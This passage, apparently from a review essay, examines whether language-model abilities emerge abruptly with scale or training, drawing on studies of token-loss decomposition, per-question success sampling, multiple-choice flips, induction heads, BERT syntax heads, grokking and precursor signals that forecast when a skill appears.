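In the arithmetic task, the researchers reweighted the training data by drawing 10% more of the examples from those that the network was about to learn. The network learned more of them earlier, but the pulses were no higher, meaning that the loss didn't drop more sharply.

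### Splitting a token's loss by direction

If a token depends on several skills, its loss can fall smoothly even when the model learns one of them suddenly. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens polygenic but could not separate the skills' contributions to the loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) proposes a method called POLCA that tries to separate them. It treats the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point, and any movement is a sum of movements along different directions, as a walk north-east is partly north and partly east.

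If the weights move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the part of the change in token *x*'s loss that comes from direction *b* is approximately

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss slopes along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. Adding up these contributions during training gives each token a separate curve for each direction. The researchers then group tokens whose curves along one direction have similar shapes.

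They measured how strongly the loss on training data curves in different directions at checkpoints throughout training, and chose the directions with the strongest curvature. They discarded any direction along which the average loss rose, reasoning that the rise probably reflected oscillation and not learning. For each remaining direction, they also discarded tokens whose loss rose along it.

The researchers tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter network that learned to add three-digit numbers. The network produced the sum digit by digit, and some digits need a 1 carried from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by digit position, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group reached 97% and contained about three-quarters of the relevant carries.

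Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted "hidden breakthroughs", groups whose curves accelerated most strongly after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. To see how much depended on the directions, they repeated the analysis with random ones, and with high-curvature directions collected from the checkpoints in shuffled order:

| How the loss was divided | Carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
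|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51% | 0% |
| By individual weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| High-curvature directions, shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30.4% |
| High-curvature directions, as in POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Random directions produced very few late breakthroughs, so dividing the loss does not by itself create many. The order of the checkpoints also made little difference. But the choice of high-curvature directions mattered a great deal. In these directions, the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights move, so selecting them could favour curves with pronounced bends. The random directions are also a weak comparison, because fifty of them in a space of 9.5 million dimensions capture, on average, about five millionths of the squared length of any movement. A better control would use directions that capture as much of the movement as POLCA's do but are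 chosen without regard to curvature.

The definition of a breakthrough is also generous, because it uses the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gently it bends. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups whose strongest bend came late, and does not measure how abrupt the bend was. The plotted curves show some fairly sudden changes, but the paper gives no transition widths to compare with those of Wang and colleagues.

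For English, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter network on Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group they could label with simple parts of speech. One group, for example, consisted of predictions of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several of these groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss remained smooth. Grouping by ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

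The loss sometimes fell on one group of tokens while rising on another. As the weights shifted along one direction, for example, it fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and rose on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. A change along one direction can also offset a change along another for the same token, so a hidden breakthrough is not a jump in the model's prediction. For these small networks, the ordinary token losses after the early phase look much as they should if the mirage argument is right, even if the separate changes that make them up are sudden.

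## Whether whole benchmark questions change abruptly

Even a complete record of how every token's loss changes with scale would not show how the chance of answering a whole question changes. Most answers are several tokens long, and there may be many correct ones. A programming problem has an unlimited number of correct solutions, and a model's success probability is the sum of their probabilities:

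$$s=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\ \prod_i P(y_i\mid \text{question},\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The loss on a reference solution reflects only one term of this sum. A model that suddenly learns a different way of solving the problem may start to pass while its loss on the reference solution hardly changes. On multiple-choice questions, the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. To learn how success on a question changes, researchers therefore have to measure it directly, usually by having the model answer the question many times.

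### Sampling until an answer passes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated success probabilities on single questions for models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them have passed. If that takes *K* samples, the estimated success probability is *r*/*K*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up after 100,000 samples, or 10,000 on programming problems.

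The method can detect success rates of about one in 100,000, but it can't measure them precisely. When sampling stops at the first success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1/40 to 3.7 times the estimate. That uncertainty is tolerable when averaging over many questions, but it makes the estimate for a single question very rough.

Hu and colleagues then tested the answer-length formula from the mirage argument, *s* = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ), where *N* is model size and *c* now covers the whole answer. Taking logarithms twice gives

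$$\log(-\log s)=\log c-a\log N,$$

which is a straight line when plotted against log *N*. Every question can have its own *c* and *a*, and a steeper line means a narrower transition.

The researchers trained one series of models on code and another on a mixture of code and text. They fitted the lines to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the average success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks were HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two BIG-bench tasks, one on calculating dates and one on naming films from emoji:

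| Benchmark and models | Measured | One line for the whole set | One line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Dates, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji films, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

Fitting a single line to the average often fails because an average of different curves does not follow the formula. For example, two questions with total losses of 0.1 and 6 have success probabilities of 90% and 0.2%, which average 45%. A single question with the average loss, 3.05, would have a success probability of only 5%.

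The first forecast in the table was off by only 0.05%, but that must be partly luck, since the other item-by-item forecasts were off by 3%, 2% and 19%. On the emoji films, the single line gave a more accurate forecast. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting. For hard questions with too few successes, the researchers had to use the loss on the reference solution instead. They also report that some questions did not follow their lines, and leave the reason to future work.

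The paper gives the success rates on two HumanEval problems, which are a rare view of how single questions change with scale:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
| Harder problem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

Success on the easier problem rose from 5% to 80% while the models grew about 14-fold, so it did not come in one jump. But it rose 30 points when model size slightly more than doubled, then only one point over the next doubling. All the rates are multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that each comes from 1,600 samples, enough to rule out sampling noise as the cause of this unevenness. Differences between training runs could still explain it, since there was only one run per size. The 0.2-billion-parameter run may have gone unusually well, or the next one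 unusually badly.

If each of the six models had answered the harder problem only once, all six would almost certainly have failed. Yet the success rate on that problem rose 13-fold while the models roughly tripled in size.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, object that PassUntil requires too much computation and was tested only on small models. They collected 100 answers per question from each model in a series. On most questions the success rate never fell as models grew, but questions differed in where the rise began, how steep it was and where it levelled off. They grouped questions with similar patterns and fitted a curve to each group. They predicted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%.

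We can learn little about jumps from this success. Xu and colleagues could not extrapolate groups of questions on which the small models showed no clear improvement, so they estimated the full score from the other groups. A question that every small model fails and a large one suddenly passes would be in one of the omitted groups. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's average result on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale.

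### Tasks that improve faster than the law allows

Under the formula, each doubling of model size divides the total loss on an answer by the same factor. Hu and colleagues looked for tasks where this factor grows with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. The line for such a task bends downwards on their plot.

They tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model sees four examples of an odd rule, such as turning "2015-10-22" into "!10!22!2015!", and has to apply it to a new case. On five tasks, performance improved at an increasing rate as models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, which left too few data points to judge the trend.

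Hu and colleagues proved that if the loss on each step of a task follows a power law, combining several steps makes improvement slow down with scale. This is the opposite of what a common explanation for emergence predicts, which is that abilities appear suddenly because several reasoning steps must all be right. The total loss is a sum of power laws, and the steps that improve slowest come to dominate it. For example, suppose one step has a loss of 8 that falls in proportion to 1/*N*, and another has a loss of 2 that falls as *N* to the power −0.25. Over three tenfold increases in size, their total falls from 10 to 1.9, 0.71 and 0.36, which means it is divided by 5.2, then 2.7, then 2.0. If all steps improve at the same rate, the total follows a power law exactly. The proof does not cover steps that a model learns suddenly.

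Their alternative is that a network contains several circuits that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines success. Suppose a crude method has a loss of 5*N*^−0.1 and a better one has a loss of 100/*N*:

| Model size *N* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, crude method | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Loss, better method | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Success with the best method | 0.7% | 1.9% | 37% | 90% |

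Extrapolating from the first two sizes would give 4% at size 100 instead of 37%, so competition between circuits can end a flat stretch with little warning. But it cannot make the rise from 10% to 90% narrower than it would be for the fastest-improving circuit alone. In the example, that rise takes a 22-fold increase in size with or without a competitor. A narrow transition would require a circuit that improves very quickly.

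The evidence for competing circuits is weak. Hu and colleagues found that a curve based on two circuits fit the results better than the straight line did. But the curve has four adjustable numbers to the line's two, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. They did not look for the circuits inside the networks, and they call their own test "superficial".

The acceleration may not have happened on single questions, because the researchers measured it on averages over 20 questions per task. They reasoned that questions testing one skill would vary little in difficulty. If difficulty does vary, averaging can create the same bend. Suppose one question in 20 has a loss of 1 at size 1, the other 19 have a loss of 40, and all follow the law with *a* = 0.5. Average success then rises from 1.8% to 3.6%, 6.3%, 32% and 69% over four tenfold increases in size. The loss implied by the average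 falls by factors of 1.2, 1.2, 2.4 and 3.1, although no single question accelerates. Fitting a line to each question would distinguish this averaging effect from competition between circuits.

### How a wrong option can reverse the result

Because a multiple-choice mark depends on which listed option is most probable, a question can flip from right to wrong while the probability of the right option rises smoothly. For example, four successively larger models might give the two options of a question these probabilities, with the rest going to text that isn't on the list:

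| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong option | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Right option's share of the two | 67% | 40% | 44% | 67% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right option doubles at every step, yet the models pass, fail, fail and pass. With more options, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 40% on the right one of four options. The model is marked right if the other 60% is divided evenly among the wrong options, but wrong if it is all on one of them.

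In the five model families that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the right and wrong options tended to become more probable together. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not simply cancel out over a benchmark, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right option. To predict when a model's answer to a question will switch between wrong and right, a forecaster would need a trend for every option on that question. Schaeffer and colleagues do not know whether such trends can be extrapolated.

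The preference behind a flip can change very gradually. If the right option's probability grows with size *N* as *N*ᵃ and the wrong option's as *N*ᵇ, the ratio between them grows as *N*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. The right option's share of their combined probability is then a Hill function of *N*, and *N* must grow by a factor of 81 to the power 1/(*a* − *b*) for that share to rise from 10% to 90%. If the right option's probability doubles with every tenfold increase in size and the wrong option's does not change, *N* must grow by a factor of about two million.

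### Twenty answers from each of six models

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent measurements using BSDProbe, a method they introduced in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* They collected 20 answers per question from each of six Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by overall score. They then fitted each question's six success rates with the closest sequence that never falls. This fit replaces neighbouring rates that are out of order with their average.

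They measure width as the share of the model ranking over which the middle half of a question's fitted gain occurs. Transitions were widest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and much narrower on PopQA and TriviaQA, which ask for short factual answers. One would expect this if a model either knows a fact or doesn't, while a science problem draws on several pieces of knowledge.

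The spacing of the models limits what these widths can show. Neighbouring models are one fifth of the ranking apart, so a jump from 0% to 100% between two neighbours has a width of 0.1. The width is the same whether the jump needed 1% more parameters or the full difference between the two models, which is a factor of 1.75 to 2.8 depending on the pair. The method can still distinguish such a jump from a very gradual rise. A question that follows the answer-length formula with *a* = 0.5 and starts at 10% for the smallest model reaches only 73% for the largest and has a width of about 0.5. Widths well below 0.5 are evidence against such a gradual curve, but they do not show that a question changed at a single point.

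BSDProbe also tested how much the intermediate models matter. With only three of the six models, always including the smallest and the largest, the estimated widths were off by 0.16 to 0.19 on average, depending on the benchmark, which is more than the entire width of a jump between neighbouring models.

The researchers' sampling settings probably made the transitions look narrower. They used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences in probability, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 80%. Suppose an answer is one token long and has a single serious competitor. With these settings, the model never gives the right answer if its true probability is below about 27%, and always gives it above about 73%. If the odds of the right answer grow in proportion to model size, the model must be 81 times larger for the true probability to rise from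 10% to 90%, but only 7 times larger for the measured success rate to rise by the same amount. Xu and colleagues' top-p of 0.7 would have a similar effect.

Many questions showed no transition. On PopQA, 62% had no fitted gain, which is not surprising because the smallest model scored 13% on the benchmark and the largest only 28%. Some of these questions may become answerable at larger model sizes, gradually or suddenly. Others may have had success rates that both rose and fell, which the fitting method can average into a flat line.

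The fitting method assumes that larger or better-scoring models are at least as likely to answer each question correctly. A separate test of this assumption was designed to wrongly flag no more than 5% of questions. It flagged 56% of questions on GPQA, 32% on MMLU, 25% on TriviaQA, 20% on PopQA, and 8% to 9% on two sets of maths problems. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the questions flagged on GPQA.

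Guessing habits are a more plausible explanation. The two smallest models scored 29% and 30% on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25%. A weak model's favourite letter may be right by chance, and a better model may get the same question wrong because it has lost the habit but not yet learned the science. This may also have happened with Wu and Lo's easy MMLU questions. It would also help to explain the broad transitions on GPQA, because real gains are mixed with changes in how the models guess.

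Some reversals come from faulty questions. One MMLU item asks for the name of a fallacy and lists both "irrelevant conclusion" and its Latin name, *ignoratio elenchi*, but only the English name is marked correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of answers marked correct out of 20 was 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1. These swings show only which of the two correct answers each model chose more often.

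In another case, a maths problem asks how many reports someone staples between 8 in the morning and 11 at night. The answer key mistakenly counts three hours instead of fifteen. The three largest models gave the right number every time and so scored zero, while the second-smallest matched the key in 19 of its 20 answers. These cases were chosen as illustrations and do not show how many of the anomalies come from faulty questions, but they are a reason to check the questions before picking out the sharpest curves on a benchmark.

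### Questions that stay wrong or keep changing

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, followed questions about high-resolution images through 26 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in their language component. They also varied the size of the images. Their 19,890 trajectories each follow one question through one series of models, sorted by average accuracy:

| Group | Average accuracy | Share of trajectories |
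|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 90% | 20.0% |
| Responsive | 20% to 90% | 49.4% |
| Stuck | Below 20% | 30.7% |

Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability of the correct option rose by an average of 24 points in the responsive group and 1 point in the stuck group. The stuck group's average change was small partly because gains and losses offset each other, with 32% of its trajectories gaining more than 5 points and 28% losing more than 5. Accuracy below 20% is worse than guessing on a four-option question, so the models probably favored a particular wrong option in many of these cases.

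This sorting does not separate gradual questions from abrupt ones. A question could average 50% because the models switch from wrong to right halfway up the scale, or because they alternate throughout. A question that only the largest few models answer correctly would count as stuck, although it may have the clearest jump of all. An average gain of 24 points could mean that every question improved by 24 points, or that about a quarter of them went from 0% to 100%. These cases can be told apart from the trajectories.

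Changes that have nothing to do with ability can also flip single answers. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the same model 786 questions about videos, varying the number of frames it saw from each. Going from 128 to 256 frames turned 23 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, so the score fell by less than a point. Almost as many answers flipped when they kept the number at 64 but chose the frames at random instead of at even intervals, with 18 right answers turning wrong and 19 wrong answers turning right. A flip after a change in scale is therefore weak evidence that scale caused it, unless one knows how many flips an irrelevant change would produce.

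Answers keep flipping within a single training run too. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model kept alternating between right and wrong on many questions, well past the early part of training. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones in the last fifth of training. A researcher who compares the final checkpoints of two model sizes sees only one point from each run. If the answer to a question is still alternating, the researcher may record a jump that would have been absent a thousand steps earlier.

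Some of this alternation probably comes from the scoring. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, even though the success probability stays near 50%. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging the weights of up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints made results on single questions steadier.

### What a denser series of models would add

None of these studies combines closely spaced model sizes with repeated training runs and many answers per question. Statistical modelling cannot replace such data. Item response models, such as those in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), assume a smooth S-shaped curve for every question and estimate only its position and steepness.

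To show that a question's transition takes less than a 25% increase in model size, researchers would need models spaced at most 25% apart. Covering the range of the six Qwen3 models would take 19 sizes, or 190 training runs with ten random seeds at each size. The repeated runs would show whether an average success rate of 50% means that all ten runs succeed about half the time, or that five almost always succeed and five almost always fail.

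Twenty answers per run would be enough to tell those two cases apart, but not to measure the ends of a transition. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly gets no correct answers in 20 attempts 12% of the time, and ten correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With 100 correct answers out of 200, that range narrows to about 43% to 57%. Sampling should also use the model's unmodified probabilities, so that the sampling settings do not make the curve steeper.

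Smaller models would make such an experiment affordable but restrict it to easy questions. The PolyPythias runs already provide ten seeds per size, but their five sizes differ by a factor of 2.3 on average, about as far apart as those in the Qwen3 series. They are more useful for measuring transitions over training steps, because each run has many saved checkpoints. Without training another model, researchers could sample answers to the same questions at every checkpoint and measure the width of each question's transition in each of the ten runs.

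## Whether something inside the network changes abruptly

Sampling many answers can show that a model's chance of getting a question right rose suddenly, but it can't show what changed in the model. Researchers study that by examining the circuits that produce the answers. If a score jumps just as a new circuit forms, and a measurement with no pass mark also shows the circuit forming quickly, the scoring rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the jump. But a circuit may also grow for a long time before it visibly affects the answers. The answers then change suddenly even though the circuit developed gradually, and measuring the circuit could in principle give some warning of the change.

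### How two weights produce a plateau and a drop

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the simplest case of a long plateau followed by rapid learning. They studied networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Suppose that a skill needs two weights, *a* in one layer and *b* in the next, and that the network has fully learned the skill when the product *u* = *ab* reaches 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *ab*)², training changes the weights at the rates

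$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(1-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(1-ab).$$

Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, because strengthening one connection achieves little while the other is close to zero. If the two weights start equal, their product obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(1-u).$$

From a starting product of one in a million, learning goes as follows:

| Time | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
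| Product *u* | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Loss, as a share of its starting value | 100% | 99.98% | 98% | 25% | 0.01% |

The product takes about 2.2 time units to rise from 10% to 90%, whatever its starting value. A smaller starting value only delays the rise. The product reaches one half after 6.9 units if it starts at 10⁻⁶, and after 13.8 units if it starts at 10⁻¹². When a skill starts weaker, its rise therefore looks sharper on a plot of the whole run, although the rise takes just as long.

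A skill that needed only one weight would also take 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90%, so multiplying two weights doesn't make the rise any faster. It does add the initial plateau, because the one-weight skill would reach 10% after only 0.1 units.

The change is sharp, but there are signs of it in advance. Until the product gets close to 1, it grows exponentially, increasing tenfold every 1.15 units. Someone who knew which weights to multiply could measure the product twice near the start and work out when the skill would arrive. The loss gives much less warning, since it has fallen by only 2% after two-thirds of the wait.

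Skills that depend on more weights appear with less warning. With three equal weights *w*, each grows at the rate *w*²(1 − *w*³). If their product starts at one in a million, each weight starts at 0.01. The wait is then about 99 units, and the product's rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2. Halfway through the wait, each weight has only doubled, to 0.02. The wait also depends far more on the starting weights. Doubling all three halves it, while doubling both weights in the two-weight case shortens it by only a tenth. This is one way the random seed could affect when a network learns a skill but not how suddenly.

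Nam and colleagues' S-shaped learning curves come from the two-weight equation. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in simulations of a more realistic nonlinear network, though they expected the match to depend on the task. Language models multiply weights in many more places, so the equation shows how a plateau can arise but not how many of a model's skills have one.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change inside language models involves attention heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a circuit that completes repeated patterns in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model should predict "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time.

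The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" holds a record of "cat". The second, the induction head, attends to a position that holds a record of the current token. When the current token is "cat", that position is "sat", and the head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Neither head can do this alone, much as neither weight in the equation above is useful without the other.

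Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. They also scored every attention head by how strongly it attended to the token that would come next if the text repeated an earlier sequence. Neither measure uses a pass/fail threshold. The high-scoring heads formed during the same doubling of the training data in which the models' use of context jumped.

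One new circuit also suddenly improved the model's predictions of some individual tokens and worsened its predictions of others. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the name "Dursleys" appears several times, and the loss on its last token dropped sharply in this window. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Mrs" had already come before "Dursley" twice.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. In the first, the researchers changed the network's design so that a single head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, then learned to benefit from context, and deeper models did so earlier. In the second, the researchers removed induction heads from small, simplified trained models, and almost all the benefit of context disappeared.

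The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for these models and ran no removal experiments on them, so two changes could seem to coincide without being closely linked. They also suggest that in this window the models may have learned a more general ability to combine heads across layers, which then produced both induction heads and other ways of using context.

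The timing depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts per update and the length of each text, and found that both affected when induction heads formed. Models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer had not formed any after a billion tokens of training.

### Grammar in BERT

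Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an abrupt change inside the network that came before the jump in behaviour. They trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in linking grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. For each type of link, the researchers measured how often the best head gave the most attention to the correct word.

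This score rose sharply at about the same point in all three runs, at the start of a steep drop in average loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP then began to climb. BLiMP is a grammar test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

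Both scores involve a threshold, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements using the amount of attention on the right word and the share of probability on the acceptable sentence. The jumps remained, and they also remained when the horizontal axis was the distance the weights had moved, so larger steps at that time are unlikely to explain them. The formal definition of a jump is less convincing because, as in the POLCA study, even a gently bending curve would meet it.

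To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Attention to related words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

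Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but I think the results only suggest that BERT usually learns grammar through it and can partly make up for its absence. The penalised models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and encouraging the structure did not improve grammar. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of the structure did no better on BLiMP.

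In the penalised runs, the average loss also hid several jumps. The models first got suddenly better at predicting words from long stretches of text, then from shorter and shorter ones, while the overall validation loss fell smoothly.

### Circuits that grow before the answers change

In the two cases so far, a continuous internal measure changed quickly. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. This improvement looks just as sudden from the outside, but the circuit responsible for it builds up slowly.

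In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.

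The researchers worked out how the finished network does this. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so that going past 113 is like completing a full turn of a circle. For two numbers *a* and *b* and each possible answer *c*, it then computes

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

which is largest when *c* is correct. The network uses five values of *k*, called key frequencies. When it adds up the five waves, they reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except these five made it better.

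Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured how well the network would do with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it would do on its training examples without them:

| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Not yet in use, as the network memorises its examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Grows and gradually takes over the training examples |
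| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Improves further, as the memorised answers fade |

The internal quantity changed gradually for 8,000 passes before the answers suddenly improved. The loss itself dropped suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the drop. A sudden drop in the loss on a token is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism behind it appeared suddenly.

The researchers could apply these progress measures only in hindsight, because the measures depend on the five key frequencies taken from the finished network. They also had no way to tell in advance how far the circuit had to develop before the test loss would fall.

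Grokking may not be typical of language models, which usually train on a great deal of text rather than repeating a small set of examples thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the delay between learning the training examples and generalising disappeared, although the training and test losses still fell sharply. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) looked for similar wave-like patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in how language models represent numbers. In ordinary language training, these patterns grew smoothly from the start.

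The same paper also trained transformers only on addition. With nine-digit numbers, they learned smoothly. With three-digit numbers, test accuracy in one run jumped quickly after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while a run with another random seed never did better than guessing. So learning can be gradual, sudden or absent even on closely related tasks.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found slow internal progress without memorisation, since each batch of training examples was new. They trained networks to find the parity of a few hidden bits, the kind of task that others later used to model scaling. Error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped rapidly. During the plateau, however, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values, in a different pattern from those of a network trained on random answers.

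The networks did not succeed just by lucky guessing. If they had, some runs should have succeeded almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The learning time also depended much more on the initial weights than on which examples came next. For a simplified network that multiplies three or more quantities together, Barak and colleagues proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time before success, if the number of input bits is large. The three-weight calculation above shows why.

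This result doesn't fit well with the comparison of attention heads to lottery tickets. If every part of a network searched for the answer independently, wider networks should keep finding it sooner, but on parity the benefit of extra width levelled off. Attention heads may still behave more like lottery tickets than the neurons in these networks do. However, learning a task at a random point in training isn't evidence that a network found the answer by random search.

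The plateau also depends on the network's design. In two of the designs, which had 100 or 1,000 polynomial neurons, the error began to fall at a steady rate right away. The same question can therefore show a sharp transition in one kind of network and a gradual one in another.

### How well a precursor predicts the jump

A precursor is an internal measurement that changes before the ability shows, and it is more useful if it can predict new runs. Independent researcher Gunner Levi Howe tested this with induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first.

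Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Those whose previous-token head reached a fixed strength earlier also tended to learn this skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head reached that strength a median of 975 steps before the model learned the skill, a lead of about 15% of the training needed. After calibrating a forecast based on the head's strength on half of the runs, Howe predicted a 300-step range for each of the other 15, and all 15 models learned the skill within their range.

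The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting a jump already in progress. The correlation is therefore a less valuable result than the long lead. Some runs may learn everything faster, in which case many earlier milestones would also predict the order.

Howe found the same sequence in models trained by others. Copying performance here is how much lower a model's loss is when a random sequence appears for the second time:

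| Model family | Tokens seen | Strength of previous-token head | Copying performance | Tokens seen at the first checkpoint with strong copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

These checkpoints show the order of the two events but not the delay between them. OLMo-2 could have learned to copy at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

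A good precursor should also be absent when the ability will not develop. Howe trained ten models on text without any repetition, where induction heads would be of no use. The models formed neither induction heads nor previous-token heads, so there were no false alarms. But this test was easy, because in that language the next token depended only on the current one. Howe then designed a language in which the token before the current one also helped predict the next. In ten runs where induction could not develop, a previous-token head formed every time, giving a false alarm.

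Howe repaired the signal by also requiring an early improvement in copying performance at the same checkpoint. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and it ranked ten normal runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. This is encouraging, but zero false alarms in ten runs is still consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

The 975-step lead held in two blind tests, one with a wider model and less repetition and one with a new version of the language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, the lead became 2.3 times as long. The signal's timing was more stable as a fraction of the time needed to learn the skill, with a median of 84% across 80 runs.

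Howe then predicted that learning would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and this held in all five runs with a new learning rate. However, for an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted range is about 1,400 steps wide, almost as wide as the 1,750-step spread between the original 30 runs. The more general rule can be used on new set-ups, but it is little help in predicting which of several similar runs will learn first.

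### The missing link to benchmark questions

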